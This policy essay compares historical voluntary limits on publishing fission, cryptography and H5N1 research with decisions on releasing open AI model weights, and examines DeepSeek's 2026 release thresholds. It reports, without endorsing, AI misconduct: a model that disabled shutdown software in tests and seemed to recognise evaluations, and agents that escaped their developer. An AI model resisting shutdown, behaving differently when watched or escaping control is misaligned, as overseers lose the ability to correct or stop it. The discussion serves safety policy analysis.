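Weart's account of Joliot's reasons rests largely on what Joliot's colleagues remembered. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team also feared that rivals would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only backers, as far as they knew, were two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway and thought a bomb was many years away.

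Joliot's explanation at the time was narrower. On 19 April he wrote to Szilard that he certainly supported an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He gave only two reasons for refusing: other people were working on the problem, and scientific papers and newspapers had already explained how much energy was at stake. He was writing politely to a man he had just turned down, and few people readily admit they are afraid of losing a race. But he had no obvious reason to hide a principled objection to secrecy, since many physicists shared it.

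Scientists in France stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, so Joliot's belief in openness was probably not absolute. It made him reluctant to be the first to try secrecy, but concern for priority and distrust of other laboratories seem to have been the deciding reasons for his refusal. These two reasons are hard to separate, because a laboratory that trusts its rivals to wait risks having them publish first. Weisskopf's offer to record the date of each paper protected scientists' credit only if the other laboratories also waited. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 history of the bomb project, also points to distrust. Smyth thought Joliot refused because an American group had sent a letter to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement to withhold results.

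A misunderstanding helped end the restraint at Columbia. Rabi concluded that the secret was out when he discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the results. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. According to Szilard, George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish because of this mistake. People in an agreement need to know who else belongs to it, or they may mistake permitted sharing for a leak.

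### The American review of 1940

American physicists kept publishing on fission for about another year. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, partly as a bargaining chip. He and Albert Einstein told the government that the paper would appear unless officials asked Szilard to withhold it and took the research seriously. Szilard also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The government's uranium committee did not act on the idea, so nobody found out whether such payments would have persuaded or offended the physicists.

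That spring Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure, which meant graphite could be used in a reactor. When Szilard asked him not to publish it, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram took Szilard's side this time, and Fermi kept the number secret. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

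Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organized these separate acts of restraint into a system. He worked through the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones, and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and a note acknowledging their authors' public spirit. No law required anyone to take part. The council soon extended the review to other military subjects, and within a year 237 journals were cooperating, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

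These terms were much like those Joliot had refused. The largest change since then was the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a leading laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". The plan also needed only American cooperation, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany were already withholding their work. Editors could do most of the enforcing because physicists needed journals to reach one another. Breit was also a member of the National Academy of Sciences, whereas Szilard had been an outsider. Breit recalled that he left Szilard out of the group he consulted because some people were prejudiced against Szilard (Weart, 1975, *Gregory Breit*).

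In June 1940, before the review began, two Berkeley researchers published a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. They hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, and authors can't volunteer a dangerous result for review if they don't recognise it as dangerous. Protests about the paper helped win support for the review.

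Smyth reports that the review was very successful and was still nominally in force in June 1945. By then there was almost nothing left to review, because most of the physicists had moved into war work. The voluntary system mattered for perhaps a year and a half, after which the government employed most of the people it was meant to restrain.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s university researchers began inventing powerful encryption methods, and the agency worried that foreign governments would adopt them or learn how weak their own codes were. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes what followed.

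In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter warning that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The writer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that the man had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that the universities would support them, and the government took no action.

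In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, and told him he could go to prison for two years if he did. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. The government withdrew both orders later that year after public protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. They proposed letting authors send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would respond promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed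 could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser, and could ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein says both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction, though he doesn't record what the authors changed. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of its authors must have taken part. Because the agency objected so rarely, this is weak evidence of how researchers would have responded to frequent demands.

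The NSA was not satisfied, because a journal could print a paper while the agency was still reading it. Officials feared that a "blockbuster" would be published, especially as commercial interest drew more people into the field. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged the voluntary system a failure and called for legislation.

The arrangement seems to have faded rather than ended with a single decision, probably because waiting became more harmful and the field grew beyond the small group that had agreed to it. Businesses needed encryption to prevent fraud, and more of the research came from companies and programmers who had no obligation to the agency. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it on the internet.

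### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers describing modified versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had funded both studies. In December its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted unanimously that the papers should be published only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Selected scientists would get the full versions, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains.

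*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project after the authors had submitted them. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that a member of Fouchier's team said the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper despite disagreeing with the advice.

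In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause did not apply to the two finished papers. The researchers extended it by almost eight months. Three of them then called for the work to resume, arguing that the conditions had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. In January 2013, the 39 signatories and one more researcher declared the pause over. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes these steps.

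The request to leave out details lasted about three months. A February meeting at the World Health Organization led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. On 30 March the NSABB reversed its advice. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's, according to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

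The board had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed, and NIH, which had funded the work, cited new and clarified information in the manuscripts. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, gave the more practical reason that there was no good international way to get the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. It is hard to know how the vote would have gone if such a system had existed. Six members still opposed publishing the paper that worried them most, and the board asked Fouchier to leave out some further information he had given it, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports.

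### Terms that held and terms that failed

| Request | Who asked | What the researchers got | Who could break it | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few refugee physicists | A record of priority and a share of others' results | Any laboratory in any country | About a month at Columbia | Joliot's refusal |
| Fission, 1940 | Breit, through a scientific body | The same, and later publication with credit | Any American author or journal | Nominally five years | War work left it little to review |
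| Cryptography | A study group that included the NSA | A prompt answer and an appeal | Any author or publisher | Some years, with no clear end | Probably the growth of the field |
| H5N1 details | A government advisory board | Publication of the rest | The authors and two journals | About three months | New information, and no way to share the details |
| H5N1 experiments | The researchers themselves | Time to answer critics | Any laboratory that hadn't signed | One year | The signatories declared it over |

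Protecting authors' credit was useful but not enough, since the physicists offered it in both 1939 and 1940 and only the second attempt worked. The 1940 review also covered nearly everyone who might otherwise have published, which was Joliot's condition. Fewer scientists had to agree because the war had already stopped most foreign laboratories from publishing. Open-weight developers in China and America face no similar outside pressure to stop releasing weights at the same time.

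Fermi's behaviour is encouraging for anyone negotiating with people who believe in openness. He thought secrecy was wrong in 1939 and absurd in 1940, yet he complied both times without changing his mind, deferring first to a majority of his colleagues and then to the head of his department. A researcher who would reject a rival's request may still accept a decision from people whose authority they respect. The NSA had less of this authority among cryptographers because it was an interested party and often couldn't explain its objections.

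Restrictions also held up better when the people who needed the information could still get it. Breit's committee sent restricted papers to other physicists from the start. The biosecurity board asked for cuts before anyone had arranged to deliver the missing details, which weakened its case with scientists abroad. Parties to an agreement on weights should therefore have supervised access ready before they ask anyone to stop publishing.

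The flu researchers could accept their pause more easily because they had set its length and could end it themselves. The pause lasted a year instead of the planned 60 days, which gives sceptics of temporary limits some support, but the researchers did resume their work.

### What is different about model weights

Most of these researchers had no product to sell. The exceptions, such as the French team with its hopes for nuclear power and the Seattle engineers with their scrambler, suggest that commercial interests make restraint harder. A physicist whose paper appeared late could still receive credit for the discovery, but a company that releases a model a year late may have lost its customers to a better one, and a certificate showing that it finished first would not win them back.

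The scientific communities were also small. Weisskopf could reach Joliot through a personal friend, and only a few dozen people worked on cryptography. Few companies can train a leading open model, but they are commercial rivals, and several are in countries whose governments distrust each other. They can also publish without a journal. A hosting site such as Hugging Face could refuse a model, as an editor could refuse a paper, but the developer could still offer the file on its own website.

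A paper conveys less than a working model does. A German physicist who read about plutonium in 1940 would still have needed a reactor and years of work. A single breach of an agreement on weights would do more damage, so the agreement needs to cover more of its field than Breit's review did. It also has less room for compromise. A virologist can publish a finding and leave out the method, but a model with some of its weights missing doesn't work. The closest a developer can come is to publish a weaker model or remove dangerous knowledge during training, and removal had little effect when OpenAI tried it with gpt-oss.

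## The security argument and the point at which advocates would withhold

Some advocates of open weights think withholding a model can be dangerous, because defenders lose a tool that attackers may get elsewhere. They often cite open source software as an example. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, begins with the programmers who challenged companies' tight control of code in the 1980s. It notes that open source software now runs most of the internet and that American federal agencies rely on it for cybersecurity.

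### Why openness can make systems safer

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies eventually capture or work out a cipher's design, which takes years to replace, but an army can change a key in minutes. Modern cryptographers follow this principle. The American government, for example, chose its standard cipher, AES, in a public competition in which rival teams tried to break each other's designs.

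Openness also lets more people look for flaws. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, an open source compression program, and caught it before it reached most Linux systems. But publishing code doesn't mean anyone is paid to check it, and reviewers can miss things. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

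Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation applied this reasoning to AI at a conference in Lisbon. Cybernews reports that he said everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, but that this also lets people fix them.

### Hugging Face's defence

The best-known example of defenders needing an open model is from July 2026, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's escaped agents. Philip Rathle of Neo4j attributed the use of GLM-5.2 to a lack of access to capable frontier models.

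Closed models often restrict security work because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. Someone investigating a break-in may need to know how malicious code works, which machines it could reach and how to reproduce the attack. A service that blocks such questions from criminals will also block some from investigators. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can remove the restrictions and keep any passwords in its records private.

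The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident counts against a "walled garden" approach, because the attacking models were closed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also cites the defence as an example of open models' flexibility, though it wrongly names Anthropic's Claude as the attacker.

The attack shows that limits on closed models can hinder defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download a capable model. Closed laboratories could approve security teams in advance, giving them the tools they need without making the weights public. But a small company may not apply for approval until it is already under attack, when even a day is too long to wait. Rathle works for another company, so his explanation of Hugging Face's choice is second-hand.

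### Where the comparison with software fails

A programmer can read source code line by line, but a file of weights is billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can link some patterns in these numbers to particular concepts, but nobody can yet confirm by reading a large model's weights that it contains no back door. Outsiders therefore learn about models mostly by testing how they behave, and they can do much of this testing without the weights.

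Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the company's public API. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it was warned, but in only 2% when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an interview with the group's leaders, nevertheless argues that open-weight models allow more outside scrutiny than closed ones. Access to the weights could help with a problem in Fangcun's own tests, where the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested and so might behave differently in normal use. Researchers with the weights can look inside the model for signs of this recognition and try to suppress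 it.

Repairs are also harder. When Freund reported the back door in XZ Utils, users had good reason to install a safe version because they were the potential victims. Someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses to help. A published fix therefore protects honest users from some faults but does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

Kerckhoffs's principle also gives open weights less support than it may seem to. Kerckhoffs could accept the enemy knowing a system's design because the key would still be secret. A developer that publishes weights keeps no equivalent of a key, since anyone who downloads the model has everything needed to remove its refusals. A closed laboratory can publish how its safeguards work and still control access to its servers. But the principle also reveals a weakness in closed laboratories, which cannot change their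 weights after a theft the way an army changes a stolen key.

### A claim that evidence can limit

Whether publishing a model makes people safer depends on what the model can do, who would use it and how quickly defenders could respond. An advocate who supports openness for security reasons should therefore be willing to withhold a model that would help attackers more than defenders. Someone who supports openness as a right could agree about the risk and still want to publish the model.

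In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei disputed the industry letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access must help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology. He worried that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

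Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has been less careful, telling Cybernews that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". If that were true by definition, there would be nothing to test. Amodei's version is easier to defend, because an open model with no dangerous abilities adds no serious risk. He calls such models a public good.

### Marginal risk, step by step

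Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Suppose a developer wants to know whether publishing a model would help criminals break into hospital computers and demand a ransom. It would take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how. Here the attackers are criminals with little technical skill.
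2. Estimate the existing risk without the new model. These criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed, so there are 1,000 break-ins.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as security updates, backups and the police. They are the reason that the other 90% fail.
4. Look for evidence of what the new model would add. The developer could compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools.
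5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including by using the model themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainty, so that others can see what would change the answer.

The table applies these steps to two models. The figures are invented, and the developer has decided in advance to accept no more than 200 additional break-ins a year.

| | Model A | Model B, more capable |
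|---|---|---|
| Attempts after publication | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Success rate before defenders respond | 11% | 15% |
| Break-ins before defenders respond | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Break-ins that defenders prevent with the model | 150 | 800 |
| Remaining break-ins | 950 | 2,200 |
| Change from the existing 1,000 | −50 | +1,200 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

Publishing Model A slightly reduces the number of break-ins. Even if defenders prevented none with it, the release would add only 100, which is below the limit. Model B can carry out long attacks with little help, so more criminals try and more succeed. Publishing it would add 400 break-ins even if defenders prevented twice as many as expected. Defenders gain more from Model B than from Model A, but the increase for attackers is larger.

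Most of these numbers are very hard to obtain for a real model. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had left some out. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That conclusion concerned the much weaker models of early 2024, and it did not show that the risk was zero.

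The framework doesn't determine how much additional harm is acceptable. Someone who sets the limit at zero would still publish Model A based on the central estimate, but might withhold it because that estimate is uncertain. Someone who values local control of AI very highly might set the limit well above 200.

### Meta, Anthropic and people who reject a limit

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts from catastrophes the company wants to prevent, including an automated break-in at a large company with good security and an unskilled person making a known biological weapon. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, Meta rates it "critical" and stops developing it. If the model would help significantly but not enough to enable the scenario, Meta rates it "high" and does not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate".

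Because Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", it depends on how a model compares with other tools. The framework's successor, which Meta applied to Muse Spark in 2026, also covers loss of control. Meta now rates a model before and after safeguards, so it can offer a model as a monitored service while keeping the weights private.

Anthropic keeps its own weights private, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals from doing so. He instead asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

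He did not name the level of ability at which a developer should keep weights private, or say what should happen after a failed test. He was hopeful about methods that might make open models safer, including research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. If a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to one module, it could publish the model without that module.

Anthropic has itself argued that restricting an ability achieves little when it is already available elsewhere. In June 2026, an American export-control order restricted access to two of its models by nationality, and the company switched both off worldwide because it couldn't practically enforce the rule. It called the order disproportionate and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that prompted the restriction. The Next Web compares this with the case for open weights, since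 in both a restriction removes the ability only from people who follow the rules. The comparison is only partly fair, because OpenAI can monitor and cut off users of GPT-5.5, so that model's availability doesn't show that an open model with the same ability would add no risk.

Few developers reject every limit, and even the companies that signed the July letter accepted targeted safeguards. Jeremy Howard goes further and opposes regulating the development of models. The Cato Institute argues against government restrictions on open models, but that position is compatible with a company setting its own threshold for withholding weights. Opposing even a voluntary threshold requires a stronger claim, such as that publishing is a duty or that secrecy always leads to worse concentrations of power.

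### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary in Chinese of its policy on systemic risks. The company says it remains committed to open weights, as Liang Wenfeng promised in 2024, but it has set conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Examples include a model that copies itself, deceives people, seeks power or improves AI systems by itself.

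DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest downloadable models and with the world's leading models available only through controlled interfaces. A high overall ranking doesn't put a model in a stricter level. The conditions below combine the accounts in Beijing News, IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

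| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An assessment that confirms this level |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis against its red lines, strict measures to reduce risk, and committee approval; it must also consider releasing the model in stages |
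| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis, committee approval, and an internal record showing a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek will not accept. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing.

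DeepSeek asks what each model can do, whether it would use that ability, and whether the safeguards available for a particular kind of release can make the risk acceptable. The last answer can differ between releases of the same model, because a website or API can filter requests and answers, but downloaded weights come without those filters. DeepSeek therefore switches off the service's filters when it tests models whose weights it plans to publish. Beijing News describes this as a rule for all such models, while IT之家 mentions it only at L2.

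The test without filters is less demanding than OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, which also removed the model's refusals. If DeepSeek's testers leave the refusals in place, they will underestimate what a skilled attacker could do.

A new AI ethics committee oversees the policy. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with any release if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It also promises to publish a model card, which describes the model and its tests, with every general-purpose model.

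### Reactions and earlier practice

In *Craintes sur l'IA*, the French technology site Clubic called the policy a real change because DeepSeek had previously published nearly all its large models. What DeepSeek tells the public has certainly changed a lot. Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek’s new model has been met with a shrug* notes that the documents released with DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 did not mention safeguards.

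DeepSeek had probably been testing for some of these dangers already. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the company had run such evaluations internally, but it did not publish them. Not publishing safety test results was normal in China. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published results for only 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian report.

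The same report attributes DeepSeek's policy to a wider change in China. Models had begun to write code and operate software on their own, and in September a national standards committee warned that the most powerful ones could get around safeguards and resist shutdown. DeepSeek may therefore have acted out of conviction, because it expected official rules, or for both reasons. Its motive will become clearer only when the policy prevents a release that would have benefited the company.

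### Weaker models instead of withheld ones

Among other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Bulgarian report, and Moonshot has also made security changes.

A developer that sets a capability threshold tells others when it will withhold a model. It could instead weaken the dangerous abilities of its models and keep publishing them without naming a threshold. This may be a good compromise if the dangerous ability is gone, but if the model has only learned to refuse, someone can train it to help again.

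Removing cyber ability is also difficult because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. A model too weak to write an attack may also be a poor assistant for a company like Hugging Face. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent could show how well they have removed the ability by letting outsiders retrain the weakened models before release and publishing how much of it returned.

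### Who measures

DeepSeek's own staff decide a model's level, how close it comes to a red line and whether the margin is sufficient. The evidence for an L3 release only has to be in an internal record. Meta also runs its own tests, though its independent directors now approve the criteria. An employee who wants to publish, or whose bonus depends on a launch, may interpret an uncertain result generously.

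Zhidongxi reports that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of the systemic risks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November. If the model's name refers to 13 August, as DeepSeek's naming of another model suggests, the assessment came out more than three months after the model. A late test can still help users and guide the next release, but it can't lead a developer to withhold weights that are already public.

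Mandatory tests of the kind Amodei wants would take the decision away from the developer's staff. They would also give the tester power over competing developers. A company is more likely to trust the tester if it knows the tests in advance, can challenge the results and sees closed models go through the same process.

### Whether a rival's release loosens the rule

DeepSeek defines its levels by comparing models, so its own model can move to a less strict level without changing. In an invented example, a DeepSeek model scores 82 on a test of hacking ability.

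| What happens | Strongest open-weight model | Global frontier | Level of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes its model | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| A closed laboratory launches a better model | 70 | 90 | L2 |
| Another developer publishes a strong model's weights | 85 | 90 | L1 |

The model is just as dangerous after these events as before, but the marginal risk of publishing it has fallen because attackers can already download something better. In the hospital example, if a rival publishes the equivalent of Model B first, there are already 2,200 break-ins a year, and a second such model adds hardly any.

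Launching a better closed model is a weaker reason to relax the rule, because it doesn't give attackers a copy they can run without supervision. DeepSeek would still analyse its model against the red lines at L2, but it would no longer have to document a safety margin.

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging the risk of Chinese systems by what the systems can do, not only by how far behind they are. DeepSeek's red lines partly meet this objection, since they are meant to apply regardless of what rivals have published. But the published conditions require a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If another developer has already published a model beyond a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could be in L1, and only the general rule against unacceptable risk could then block its release.

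Relative thresholds are common outside China too. Meta's threshold applies to models that would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model would no longer meet it if someone else had published an equally capable one. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has such a rule, the least cautious one can free all the others from their limits.

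### Whether any developer has withheld a model

In the days after publishing its policy, DeepSeek did not announce that it was withholding a model under it. The policy may rarely require withholding in the near future. By the company's own tests, V4 was three to six months behind the leading American models in April, and a model that far behind would normally fall below L3. DeepSeek might still reach L3 in one area, such as cyberattacks, while trailing in others. Anthropic and OpenAI also give their strongest cyber models only to chosen customers, so if DeepSeek can't test those models, it may place the frontier too low and put its own model in a stricter level than necessary.

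The nearest cases at other companies are Muse Spark, which Meta also had commercial reasons to keep closed, and GPT-2, which OpenAI held back without a written threshold. OpenAI did apply its biology threshold to ChatGPT Agent, but it offered that model only as a closed service. None of these cases shows a threshold named in advance leading a developer to withhold weights it had a strong commercial reason to publish.

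### Whether a threshold can hide a commercial choice

A model that matches the global frontier is dangerous in more ways than its predecessors, but customers will also pay the most to use it. A company could therefore cite a safety policy to withhold the weights of its most profitable models while selling access through an API. DeepSeek could do this without breaking its own rules, because it assesses its API separately from its weights.

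According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, make a similar accusation against closed laboratories, warning that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

DeepSeek's separate levels for each risk area make the accusation easier to test in its case. Suppose it trains a model that leads the world at accounting and translation but is below L3 in all four risk areas. The model would be valuable as a closed service, but the L3 condition would not apply. Publishing the weights would be good evidence that the threshold is about safety. If DeepSeek withheld them and cited danger without publishing any results, the commercial explanation would be more likely.

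DeepSeek's response to a rival's release would also help show whether it was withholding a model for safety or to protect sales. If it withholds an L3 model and another company then publishes a more dangerous one, most of the safety reason for withholding disappears. A developer that cared only about marginal risk would publish soon afterwards, unless its model also crossed a red line, while one protecting its sales would look for another reason to wait.

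Developers that want a binding agreement could compare new models with a fixed set of older ones, so that the threshold for withholding weights doesn't rise with every launch. They would still need to decide what happens when a developer outside the agreement publishes a model above that threshold. They could review the rule together and require several weeks' notice before anyone else publishes, so that one release doesn't immediately end everyone's restraint.

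Biology is probably the easiest area to start with. Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek already test for biological risks, and defenders gain less from having the same model as attackers in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei also thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because it would be in its own interest.

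## Open weights as national strategy

A developer can set its own threshold for withholding weights, as DeepSeek did in December 2026, but its government may have other plans for the model. A government can benefit from open models even if it has no opinion about openness and earns nothing from them.

Suppose a bank in Brazil adopts an open Chinese model. Its engineers build their tools around the model's formats, so the bank will probably consider the same developer's next model first. If enough foreign businesses adopt the model, other software companies start designing products to work with it, and its developer gains influence over technical standards. The developer's choices about how the model answers political questions also affect the bank's customers.

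Holding the weights protects the bank from losing its model because of a foreign government's order. An American export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models worldwide in June 2026, but a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. A country whose businesses depend on a rival country's AI services therefore has reason to use open models or to support a developer of its own.

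Publishing weights also helps a country that is short of chips. Answering users' questions takes a lot of computing power, and American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. If a Chinese developer publishes its weights, foreign users can run the model on their own chips or on chips rented from an American cloud company. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Publishing doesn't provide the chips to train the next model, although laboratories that can study each other's work may waste less computing power on repeating it.

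### China's encouragement of open source

China's five-year plan of March 2021 supported open source communities and encouraged companies to open their software code. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, extended this policy to AI in its "AI Plus" plan. The plan called for open source projects with international influence and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to such projects.

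Xi Jinping has promoted the policy himself. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). He later proposed an open source AI community for BRICS, a group of mostly developing countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes this as an attempt to give poorer countries an alternative to costly Western systems.

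Chinese companies seem to have published open weights mostly for their own reasons, though DT Next's *AI Hegemony* calls DeepSeek's open models central to China's strategy. Moonshot switched to open weights after its first closed model attracted little interest. Baidu's founder still dismissed open source in 2024, three years after the five-year plan, and Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models only in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success had changed the market. The government's encouragement didn't make companies publish, but it did make publishing respectable and politically safe.

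The policy has coincided with wide adoption. In the Hugging Face download records that Longpre and colleagues analysed, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers' models for about 16%. The lead is small, the figures are more than a year old, and a copy that a student tries once counts the same as one that serves a bank's customers.

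### The draft export controls

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its first serious limits on sending model weights abroad. The ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions that would require a licence.

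The restrictions would apply to the weights and source code of the most capable models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three thresholds: two trillion weights, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which is above the first threshold. The training threshold is about 17 times the computation Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data" to be restricted. Chinese regulators define this broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

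The draft is lenient towards open source in other ways. The Straits Times reports that it would not cover open source technology already in the public domain, and that officials promise simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open source exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that access through an API would need no licence. A company with a very large new model might therefore find it easier to sell access abroad than to publish the weights.

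Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the list is not yet final. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this and thinks Beijing is gathering information to help it decide what to license. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

Chinese companies reacted to the draft in different ways. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation, while Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max later that month only as a hosted service. Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep its model closed, so its decision is weak evidence that the draft changed anything.

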